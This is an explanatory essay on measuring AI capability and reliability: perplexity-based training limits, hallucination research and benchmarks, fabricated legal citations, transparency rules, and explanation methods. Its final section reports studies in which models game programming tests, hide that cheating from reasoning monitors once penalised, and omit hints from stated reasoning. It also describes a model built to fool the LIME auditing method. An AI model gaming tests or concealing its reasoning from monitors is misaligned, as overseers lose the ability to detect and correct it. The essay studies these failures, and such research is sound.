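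They suggest using perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. If the next token is "penicillin" and the model gave it a probability of 40%, its loss on that token is −ln 0.4, or about 0.92. At 80%, the loss would be about 0.22. The average loss over a long text is the log-perplexity, or pretraining loss, and lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), makes the case for this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He argues that a model's intelligence comes mainly from learning to predict a very large body of data, and that other methods mostly harness that intelligence.

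Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that OpenAI's log-perplexity, where lower is better, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. Pachocki expects transformative new capabilities to appear at a log-perplexity between about 0.70 and 0.68. OpenAI would have taken about eleven months to cross that range at the earlier rate, but would take about seven weeks at the recent rate. Any safeguards tied to a limit in that range would have to be ready very soon after a model reached it.

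However, perplexity covers only the first stage of training. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026), GPT-5.2 has about the same perplexity as GPT-4, which is almost three years older, because nearly all the progress in between came from later stages. One of these is reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for doing tasks well. GPT-4o and o3, for example, have roughly the same loss but score 127 and 149 for overall capability, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). A limit could even stop a less capable model while allowing a more capable one, since GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026).

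That report covers the reply by Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own loss curve. Kaplan worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more likely to make a model act against people's intentions. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov used 19 downloadable models to estimate how much progress would continue under such a limit. At the same perplexity, their capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best downloadable models overall. If the result holds for the leading companies' models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress.

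Perplexity scores are also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models divide text into many more tokens per word, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose one model treats a word as a single token and gives it a probability of 25%, for a loss of 1.39. Another splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 50%. The two models predict the word equally well, but the second has an average loss per token of only 0.69. Adjusting for the number of tokens would solve this, and Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think an outside body could fairly easily create a shared test text.

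Larsen and colleagues worry more about cheating. A model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, because it would give some of the text a probability of zero, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one. Companies could also keep discovering better training methods that a limit stopped them from using, and capabilities could then jump if the limit was relaxed or somebody broke it. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, because it would slow progress and companies could improve the standard over time.

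Even with these repairs, perplexity would not measure the gap between AI and people. Language models already predicted the next token better than people did before ChatGPT existed, so the score does not show when a system has become too capable for people to control. Kaplan also wants to track other things, including how well a model can evade monitoring. That is closer to what the first limit is supposed to protect, since people might be able to reliably monitor only one of two models with the same perplexity.

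## Hallucination and robustness

A model can predict text very well and still invent facts. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, though Kalai was born in the autumn. The researchers, most of them at OpenAI, trace such errors to how models learn from text and how developers grade them afterwards.

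### Why prediction leads to errors

Kalai and colleagues compare writing a statement with the simpler task of judging whether a given statement is valid. Their example is a test that mixes true statements about birthdays with an equal number of false ones. Any language model can be used to judge them, because it assigns each statement a probability. A statement is judged valid if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible false statements.

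A model can fail this test in two ways, and both cause errors when it writes. If it gives a false statement a probability above the threshold, it will sometimes write that statement. If it gives a true statement too little probability, most of the missing probability goes to false ones. Adding these up gives a lower bound:

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − |V|/|E| − δ

The 2 appears because true and false statements each make up half of the test. |V| is the number of valid responses and |E| the number of wrong ones. A question about a birthday has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates, so |V|/|E| is about 0.5%. The last term, δ, compares how often the model's own writing clears the threshold with how often real text does. The first stage of training pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions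 by rescaling its probabilities. If a model fresh from that stage, known as a base model, misjudges 20% of birthday statements and δ is close to zero, it will give a wrong birthday at least 39% of the time.

Language models can only learn birthdays one by one because they follow no pattern, unlike spelling, which models judge well and rarely get wrong. For facts like birthdays, Kalai and colleagues show that a base model's error rate should be at least roughly the share of training examples whose fact appears only once.

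That result builds on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species seen only once, about a fifth of future sightings will probably be of new species. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday examples in the training text concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else, about 20% of later questions will probably concern people whose birthday the text never gave. The model can't know those dates, but it guesses them because text that mentions somebody's birthday usually gives the date. The exact bound subtracts a few small terms, which lower it from 20% to about 18% with 100 million training examples and δ at zero. The bound assumes error-free training text, and the errors in real text would probably make the model hallucinate more.

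Other errors occur because the model is poorly suited to the task. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. Models process text as tokens rather than letters, and may split the word into chunks such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K". DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly. Better models can remove this kind of error, but reasoning cannot recover a birthday that the training text never mentioned.

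Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, argue that every possible language model must hallucinate. In one proof, they list all models and all questions, then define a "truth" that differs from the first model's answer to the first question, the second model's answer to the second, and so on. Every model is then wrong at least once. Another proof relies on the fact that no program can work out, for every program, whether it will eventually stop (the halting problem).

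These proofs show that no model can answer every question correctly, but they do not show that every model must invent answers, because they either count "I don't know" as a wrong answer or do not allow it. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system combining a question-and-answer database with a calculator, and programmed to say "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. It would imitate ordinary text very poorly, and so have a large δ, but a physician asking about drug interactions does not need it to imitate ordinary text.

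### Grading that rewards guessing

Developers could use the later stages of training to teach models to abstain when they are unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know". Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and the tenth gave partial credit.

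Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold, t, in the question itself. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a mistake costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2, which would fit a threshold of two thirds.) A model with an 80% chance of being right gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering. At 60% it loses 0.6 points and should abstain.

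The table below compares two hypothetical models on 100 questions. They do equally well on 60 of them. The cautious model abstains on the other 40, while the guessing model answers them all and gets 5 right.

| | Cautious model | Guessing model |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 50 | 55 |
| Wrong | 10 | 45 |
| Abstained | 40 | 0 |
| Score with no penalty | 50 | 55 |
| Score with 3 points off per mistake | 20 | −80 |
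| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 10% | 45% |
| Wrong answers as a share of questions attempted | 17% | 45% |
| Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly | 20% | 100% |

Older versions of the American SAT penalised wrong answers in a similar way. Kalai and colleagues want to add the penalty to the main benchmarks on which developers compete, because a separate hallucination test is easy to ignore. The threshold would be somewhat arbitrary. No single penalty suits both a wrong birthday, which is embarrassing, and a wrong drug interaction, which can kill. The scheme also fits long answers badly, since they can mix nineteen true statements with one false one.

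### Whether models can tell when to abstain

Penalising mistakes helps only if something in the model tracks its chance of being right. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for such a signal in ten small open models, using answerable and unanswerable questions. Some of the unanswerable questions had no definite answer, and others came with a passage that lacked the necessary information.

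Just before each model responded, the researchers compared the scores of the most likely token to start an answer and the most likely token to start an abstention. The margin between them correctly predicted whether the model would answer or abstain 97.6% of the time. Given one answerable and one unanswerable question, the margin favoured answering more strongly for the answerable one about 81% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance. But it still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

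Nguyen and colleagues then trained adjustable switches on each model's components to find which ones caused the decision to answer or abstain. Typically about 5% of the components mattered. Those that promoted answering acted in the earlier layers, while those that promoted abstaining acted later and were often too weak to reverse the decision. A small extra program that read the activity of these components made the right choice 12.2 percentage points more often and cut needless abstentions by a factor of 2.5. The second result matters because any model can avoid hallucinations by always abstaining.

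This supports the view that some hallucinations come from using available information badly rather than from lacking it. The method also worked on models with up to 35 billion parameters, still much smaller than the leading ones. It needs access to a model's internals, which a hospital that rents a commercial model does not have. It also covers only part of the problem, because the question of Kalai's birthday has a correct answer that the model lacked.

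### What a hallucination rate measures

The last three rows of the table all give reasonable definitions of a hallucination rate, and for the cautious model the rates range from 10% to 20%. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, used the definition in the bottom row when it launched in 2025, which is how often a model gives a wrong answer when it does not have the right one.

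Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that Google's unreleased Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 4.2% in the benchmark's November 2026 results, the lowest of any model that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. Voss describes this as a share of factual questions in general. If Artificial Analysis still uses its original definition, the rate is a share of only the questions the model did not answer correctly. Those were at most 55% of the total, so wrong answers made up at most 2.3% of all questions. Among the 25 models in Stanford's AI Index for 2026, which drew on the same benchmark, the lowest rate was about 22%. The best models have evidently improved a great deal, although changes to the benchmark may explain some of the difference.

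Hallucination rates are far higher when models write long answers about obscure material. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models in 950 conversations about law, medical guidelines, research papers and programming. A second model asked follow-up questions, and the model under test had to cite sources for its factual claims. Outside programming, an automatic judge split each response into claims, searched for the cited sources and read them. The hallucination rate was the share of checkable claims whose cited source did not exist or did not support them.

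On HalluHard, Claude Opus 4.5 had a hallucination rate of about 60% without web search and 30% with it. HalluHard and AA-Omniscience count different things, so the gap between their results does not mean that AA-Omniscience is wrong or that models got seven times better in a few months. HalluHard counts claims, uses deliberately obscure topics and fails a true claim that has the wrong source. One example is the claim that the benchmark SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The cited paper exists but says that the answers should not change over time, so a reader who only checked that the paper was real would miss the error.

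The judge also makes mistakes. Two postgraduates spent about ten hours checking more than 120 claims from ten responses. They agreed with each other on whether the source supported the claim in 92.5% of cases, and the judge agreed with their consensus in 87.9%. The judge is accurate enough to show that web search helps a lot, but not to reliably separate two models whose scores differ by only a few points. The models tested date from late 2025, and later ones have probably improved.

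Benchmarks made from exam-like questions can also miss the errors that matter to the public. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks, on topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that many answers were accurate and that no chatbot repeated the main falsehoods about the most sensitive topics. The errors were often ones of scope, where chatbots presented old figures as current or applied one UK nation's rules to all four. Even though the chatbot invented nothing, someone who follows such an answer may miss a benefit they are entitled to.

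### Getting the same answer twice

Full Fact also scored consistency, which is one part of robustness, and found a handful of clear failures. Most benchmarks would not detect them because they include each question only once. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which Google DeepMind released in November 2026, tests consistency directly with 544 easy questions in families of four close variants. One question involves counting the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them.

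The benchmark reports the share of single attempts a model gets right and, as a stricter score, the share of families on which it succeeds consistently across variants and repeated runs. The five best models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right but averaged only 85.8% on the stricter score. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led with 92.4%, according to *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026). Given several attempts, the top five could solve something in every family, so they mostly had the ability but did not use it consistently.

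Some of this drop follows from probability alone. A model that is right 97% of the time will get four independent attempts all right only 89% of the time. The errors are still a problem for anyone who wants to automate a task, since a step that runs a thousand times a day at 97% accuracy will fail about thirty times.

The scores probably understate how reliable models are on ordinary easy questions. The researchers kept a starting question only if a failure would look absurd and at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had failed it at least once in four tries. Pictures caused 73% of the wrong answers, so a hospital that processes only text has less reason to worry than the headline figure suggests.

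Users can also get a model to abandon a correct answer by repeating a false one. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers repeatedly gave seven models a false statement, such as that a square has five sides. Some models accepted the statement, rejected it and then accepted it again. The share of responses that affirmed it ranged from 0.08% to 12.3% depending on the model, so the choice of model matters more than any general statement about chatbots.

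### Which weaknesses fade

Findings about language models go out of date quickly. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) reran the experiments behind 50 widely cited findings, using 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They fitted a trend to each effect and called a finding expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remained.

By that measure, 22 findings had expired, 17 had weakened, 8 persisted and 3 had grown stronger. The expired findings include miscounting letters, dropping a correct answer when a user objects, and inventing references. In 2023, Walters and Wilder found that 55% of the citations in literature reviews by ChatGPT were fake. Queen and Zou tested recent models with the same prompts and found that they rarely invented citations. The weakened findings include invented software packages and hallucinations in specialised fields,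 both of which still occurred.

Three findings strengthened. Models that grade other models' work favour their own output more than before, and the "random" numbers models pick are less random. Their praise also follows the user's preferences more closely, which is a problem for a physician who asks a model to confirm a diagnosis. However, six of the eleven findings about sycophancy and deception expired, so it would be wrong to conclude that models have become more sycophantic in general.

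This record suggests that hallucination is not a fixed property of language models. But even if errors become rarer per answer, their total can grow as people ask for more answers. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 contain 146,932 references to works that do not exist. These false references were most common in fields that had adopted AI quickly and among small teams of early-career authors. Moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them. Authors in 2025 were using older models than those that did well in Queen and Zou's tests, so the figures for 2026 may be lower. The existing false references will still remain in the literature, and later models may train on them.

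### Retrieval and citations

The most common design response is retrieval, in which the system looks up documents and the model answers from them. This directly addresses the problem of facts that the training text mentioned once or never. It can also supply current information, though the stale figures that Full Fact found show that web access does not guarantee this. HalluHard provides good evidence that retrieval works but is not enough. Web search halved the rate of hallucinated claims, and most of the remaining ones misreported what a real source contains.

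Retrieval also does not reduce the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues note that when a search finds no clear answer, ordinary grading still rewards making one up. A similar failure occurs when a file never reaches the model. In *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received*, Hetzscholdt cites an OpenAI test in which the o3 model was asked about images that the testers had deleted, and answered anyway 86.7% of the time. OpenAI reported in August 2025 that o3's successor, GPT-5, did so 9% of the time, so training can largely fix this. A simpler safeguard is for the software to show the user which files it read.

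Citations help only if readers can check them quickly. A link to a forty-page guideline makes an answer look better supported without making it much easier to verify, whereas linking to the relevant paragraph and highlighting the supporting sentence may cut the check to a few seconds. The note-taking model could link each statement in the draft to the moment in the recording that supports it. The invented penicillin allergy would then have no link, or a link to an unrelated passage.

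### Stated confidence and how people read it

A system can also answer and say how sure it is. This requires good calibration, meaning that its stated confidence matches its accuracy, and early chatbots were very badly calibrated on hard questions. Scale Labs, which runs a leaderboard for the expert-level test *Humanity's Last Exam*, asked models to state their confidence in each answer. When the test appeared in early 2025, the models got fewer than 10% of the questions right and had calibration errors above 80%. For instance, a model with 90% confidence and 8% accuracy has a gap of 82 percentage points.

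Later training may be part of the cause. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which show that the base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions but became less so after reinforcement learning. If so, developers need to preserve the calibration that base models already have.

Good calibration helps readers only if they understand how confident the model is. Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people answers from language models and asked how likely each was to be right. People overestimated the answers' accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident, even though the longer answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's internal confidence, people's estimates became more accurate.

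How a system words its uncertainty also affects how much people rely on it. In a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions with help from an AI search engine. Phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" lowered their confidence in the system and made them less likely to accept its answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. This complicates Shneiderman's case against software that poses as a person, because the more human-sounding wording did more to make people careful. A percentage or a coloured warning might convey uncertainty without sounding like a person, but designers would have to test whether readers understand it.

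In both experiments, the expressed uncertainty varied from answer to answer. The standard notice that a chatbot "can make mistakes" is the same under every answer, so it cannot help anyone decide which ones to check.

### Checking tools

Software can check some outputs much more reliably than a model can produce them. Running a program will usually reveal calls to functions that do not exist, and searching a library catalogue will reveal an invented book. Another easy check is to ask the model the same question several times. The three different birthdays for Kalai were a clear sign that the model was guessing, but repetition does not reveal a mistake that a model makes every time.

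Checking whether a source supports a claim is much harder, and took HalluHard's postgraduates about five minutes per claim. The paper's automatic judge is far cheaper, but its verdicts differed from theirs on about one claim in eight. Mohsin and colleagues rightly add that a language model used as a checker is also fallible. An imperfect checker still helps if it tends to make different mistakes from the model it checks, but two copies of the same model may well share their mistakes.

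### Invented cases in court

In the American case *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawyer whose client was suing an airline used ChatGPT for research and filed a brief that cited six court decisions that did not exist. The lawyer had asked ChatGPT whether one of the decisions was real, and it had answered yes. In June 2023 the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

Many more lawyers have made the same mistake since. Voss reports that a public tracker had found 1,598 American court cases with AI-fabricated citations by June 2026, up from about 200 a year earlier. Hetzscholdt put the number of cases with sanctions at more than 2,000 in October, but did not say whether that figure covers only the United States. In one of the costlier cases, two attorneys had to pay more than $110,000 for briefs that cited 15 nonexistent cases and included eight invented quotations.

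The tracker's count of fabrications in legal filings rose about eightfold in the year to June, while new models were inventing fewer references. The count could rise even as models improved because more people are using AI to write legal documents, some of them use older or weaker models, and judges and opposing lawyers now know what to look for. The tracker also counts only the fabrications that somebody noticed, and nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings were accurate. It is good evidence that the harm is common, but not of how often a model invents a case.

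Court filings are also where a simple tool should work best. Software that looked up every citation in a database of court decisions would have flagged all 15 nonexistent cases before filing. Comparing quotations with the text of real decisions would have exposed invented quotations. A real case that does not support the lawyer's argument is much harder to catch. Magesh and colleagues, who supplied many of HalluHard's legal questions, tested commercial legal research tools in 2024. Although these tools retrieved real documents, they gave false or wrongly sourced answers to between 17% and 33% of queries.

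When court filings contain hallucinated citations, American judges have mostly punished the lawyers, who have a professional duty to check what they sign. In May 2026, Voss reports, a Munich court instead held a developer, Google, directly liable for harmful hallucinations in the AI summaries above its search results, on the grounds that they were Google's "own statement". If other courts follow, developers will pay for wrong answers but not for abstentions, which is similar to how Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to score models. Fining lawyers encourages them to check citations, but it gives developers much less reason to build that check into the product.

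## Opacity and transparency

A lawyer can look up a case that a chatbot cites, but not the reason the chatbot cited it. Similarly, a physician whose AI-drafted note contains an invented penicillin allergy can't look up why it is there. People use the word "transparency" for three different remedies to this problem. The developer could disclose how it trained the model and how often the model invents allergies. The software could explain a single output by pointing to the words in the recording that led to the allergy. Or a researcher could inspect the model's internals by tracing the calculation that made "penicillin" a likely next word.

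Disclosure is useful to regulators, journalists and hospitals choosing a product, because they have to judge a system as a whole. The physician needs an explanation of this draft, and so does a patient who wants to contest it. Inspection requires specialists with access to the model's parameters, so it mostly serves developers and any auditors they let in. One remedy does not guarantee another, since anyone can download an open model's parameters, for example, without learning what text its developer trained it on or why it gave a particular answer.

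### Disclosure about a system

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores the companies behind major generative models on 100 indicators of what they publish. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), gave 13 companies an average score of 40, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. Companies were most secretive about their training data, the computing power they used, and the use and effects of their finished models.

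The fall in the average score probably overstates how much more secretive the companies became. According to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the researchers added indicators and made several old ones harder to meet. They also scored xAI and Midjourney for the first time, and without those two the average would have been about 45. A high score shows only that a company has published information about a model; the model may still be inaccurate or biased.

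Companies also share some information only in private. The non-profit Partnership on AI warns in its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour confidential disclosure. A regulator may be able to act on a confidential report, but a hospital comparing two products cannot read it.

The European Union's AI Act requires some public disclosure. The duties in its Article 50 took effect on 2 August 2026 and apply whether or not the law classes a system as high-risk (Goodwin, *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*, 2026).

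| What Article 50 covers | Who has the duty | What they must do | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots and other systems that interact directly with people | The provider | Let people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious | 2 August 2026 |
| AI-generated audio, images, video and text | The provider | Mark the output so that software can detect its origin | 2 August 2026 for new systems; 2 December 2026 for those already on the market |
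| Systems that infer emotions or sort people by biometric data | The organisation using the system | Inform the people it is used on | 2 August 2026 |
| Deepfakes, and AI-generated text on matters of public interest | The organisation using the system | Disclose that the content is artificial | 2 August 2026 |

The later date in the second row gave existing generative systems four extra months, according to *Digital omnibus on AI*, a summary by the law firm Cobalt. Content in circulation before 2 August does not need a mark. Breaches of Article 50 carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation.

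These duties concern whether AI was involved, and a label does not show whether the content is true or why the model produced it. They would do little in the clinic, because the physician already knows that a model drafted the note, the patient never interacts with the model, and nobody publishes the result. The Act also requires high-risk systems to be clear enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output, which is closer to what the physician needs. But the EU postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026. Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me?* reports that most now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as robot-assisted surgical devices, from August 2028.

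### Explanations of a single output

The most common explanations, called feature-based, estimate how much each feature of the input, such as an applicant's income or a patch of an X-ray, contributed to the output. One popular method uses a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its members.

Suppose a bank's model scores mortgage applicants out of 100, and the average score is 50. For one applicant, knowing only the income would raise the expected score to 70, and knowing only the debts would lower it to 40. Knowing both gives the actual score of 45. Income therefore adds 20 points if the method counts it first (from 50 to 70) but only 5 if debts come first (from 40 to 45), for an average of +12.5. Debts subtract 10 points if they come first and 25 if they come second, for an average of −17.5. The two contributions add up to −5,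 the difference between this applicant's score and the average.

For images, the software usually shows the contributions as a heat map that highlights the most influential areas. In either case, the explanation describes the model but does not show whether the model is right. For example, an applicant who learns that debts lowered their score by 17.5 points still does not know whether a score of 45 is fair.

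Explanations can also misdescribe the model. Many explanation methods alter the input slightly and measure how the output changes. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues exploited this by building a model that predicted reoffending from race alone, except when it detected an altered input, in which case it used harmless features. LIME, a popular explanation method, therefore attributed the model's predictions to those harmless features. A developer with something to hide could mislead an auditor who relies on such explanations in the same way.

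Feature-based explanations have worked best for people who build and check models. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted which intensive-care patients would die. One of its strong predictors turned out to be a visit from a priest. The prediction might be accurate, but it would fail in a hospital with different religious customs. A developer who spots the problem can remove that input. A physician at the bedside has minutes instead of weeks, and has to notice that something is wrong from the explanation for a single patient.

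In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (*JAMA*, December 2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested whether clinicians can do this. The study involved 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read up to nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Two cases came without AI predictions, to establish a baseline. Six came with predictions, three from a standard model and three from one that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model, for instance, diagnosed pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older.

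The researchers randomly assigned 226 of the clinicians to see a heat map with each prediction, while the other 231 saw only the predictions. When the model was biased, the heat map highlighted areas irrelevant to the diagnosis, which should have been a warning. Baseline accuracy, the share of diagnostic judgements that were correct, was 73.0%.

| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy from baseline |
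|---|---|
| Standard model, predictions only | +2.9 percentage points |
| Standard model, with heat maps | +4.4 percentage points |
| Biased model, predictions only | −11.3 percentage points |
| Biased model, with heat maps | −9.1 percentage points |

The heat maps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost with the biased model, and that difference was not statistically significant. The margin of error allowed for a benefit of up to 7 points, or for slight harm. The clinicians were judging written cases in an online survey, and most had not known that a model could be systematically biased in this way. With training, they might have read the heat maps better. Still, the hope was that explanations would expose a bad model to ordinary busy clinicians, and the heat maps mostly failed to do this.

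Smaller studies suggest similar problems. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes one such study, in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Working alone, they were right 82.5% of the time. This rose to 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a heat map, but the last gain was not statistically significant. The neurosurgeons did the three conditions in sequence, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

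*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* helps explain why the benefit is so small. In a mock intensive-care unit, 19 physicians prescribed fluids and blood-pressure drugs for simulated patients with sepsis, and some of the AI's recommendations were unsafe. The physicians looked longer at the unsafe recommendations than at the safe ones, so they seem to have noticed that something was odd, but they did not look longer at the explanations for them. Physicians who rated the explanations as useful did not spend more time looking at them either.

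That last result casts doubt on research that relies on what people say about explanations. The review rated only eight of the studies it covered (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias, and several of the eight measured trust, understanding or satisfaction instead of accuracy. In one of them, 118 people who were not clinicians preferred explanations showing how an image would have to differ for the model to change its answer. More trust is an improvement only if the model is reliable. Explanations seem to help mainly when people also find out whether their decisions were right.

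Language models can explain their answers in prose, which is easier to read than a heat map and sometimes easier to check. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a trial in Lahore in which researchers planted a wrong diagnosis in an AI's advice. The advice supported the diagnosis with a test of muscle activity that was not in the patient's file. Checking the explanation against the file would have been enough to catch the error, but a physician who skimmed it would have seen a specific and convincing reason to accept the diagnosis.

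### Interfaces that let people try inputs first

Shneiderman thinks designers should try to make explanations less necessary. In his lecture *Human-Centered AI* (2021), he contrasted explanations given after a decision with "prospective" interfaces, which people explore beforehand so that the decision does not surprise them. His example is a mortgage application. In the usual design, the applicant enters the loan amount, monthly income and savings, then presses a button. If the bank refuses the loan, it explains that a smaller loan, a higher income or more savings might have helped. In the prospective design, the applicant adjusts the same three quantities with sliders and sees how the result changes.

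The sliders apply direct manipulation to a model's decisions. If the bank lends to people who score 60, the applicant can use the sliders to see exactly how much less they would have to borrow to reach that score, which the list of contributions could not show.

In 2019, Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues showed people an algorithm for ranking university applicants. People who could change an applicant's details and see how the ranking changed understood the algorithm better than people who saw a static page, but they took longer. Their trust in the algorithm did not rise, which may be appropriate, since someone who understands an algorithm may also see its faults.

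Sliders work because a mortgage decision depends on a few quantities that the applicant understands. Applicants can also use them to learn how to present themselves to the bank, so a lender worried about fraud might refuse to offer sliders. Nor do sliders show whether the bank's threshold is fair. People could explore a discriminatory model without noticing the discrimination, unless they happened to vary the feature that triggers it.

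A language model's input may be an hour of conversation, and nobody can build sliders for that. The physician could still try a cruder test. If the patient mentioned that her mother was allergic to penicillin, the physician could delete that sentence from the transcript, have the model write the note ten more times, and compare the results with drafts from the full transcript. If most drafts with the sentence list the patient as allergic and none without it do, the model probably confused mother and daughter. One draft would prove little, because the model picks its words partly at random. Few physicians would have time for this, but the company that sells the software could run such tests routinely.

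### Written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer and then use it when answering, but this text is an incomplete explanation of the answer. The model also does a great deal of calculation for every token, none of which appears in the text. Developers mostly reward the final answer, so a model can do well in training even if its reasoning leaves out what determined that answer. Sometimes the answer is already settled before the model writes the reasoning, which then only justifies it.

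Researchers can test whether a model's stated reasoning reveals what led to its answer by planting a hint. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint towards a particular answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it. If the model switches to that answer, the hint almost certainly caused the change, and faithful reasoning would mention it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Newer models may differ, but the experiment shows that reasoning can read well and still omit the main cause of an answer.

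Reasoning can still be very informative, especially when a task is too hard for the model to complete without writing out the steps. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues studied an OpenAI model that sometimes took shortcuts in programming tasks, such as making the tests pass without fixing the program. A weaker model used as a monitor caught 95% of the shortcuts when it could read the reasoning and 60% when it saw only the actions and outputs. The plan to cheat was often explicit in the reasoning.

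When Baker and colleagues penalised a model for such plans, it learned to cheat without writing about it. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, the blogger thezvi drew from this result the rule that developers should never train a model on the signal they use to detect its misbehaviour. Training on that signal removes the evidence and may leave the behaviour in place.

Google broke this rule by accident in training described in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), where a penalty for shortcuts also reached the model's written reasoning. To estimate the effect, Google analysed a small training run that was not part of any released model. Vincent Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the course of training, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of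 shortcuts that the model took but failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 by the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46. Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was improving. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly level, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. However, this was one small run. Even at the end, the model mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts, so its reasoning was still of some use.

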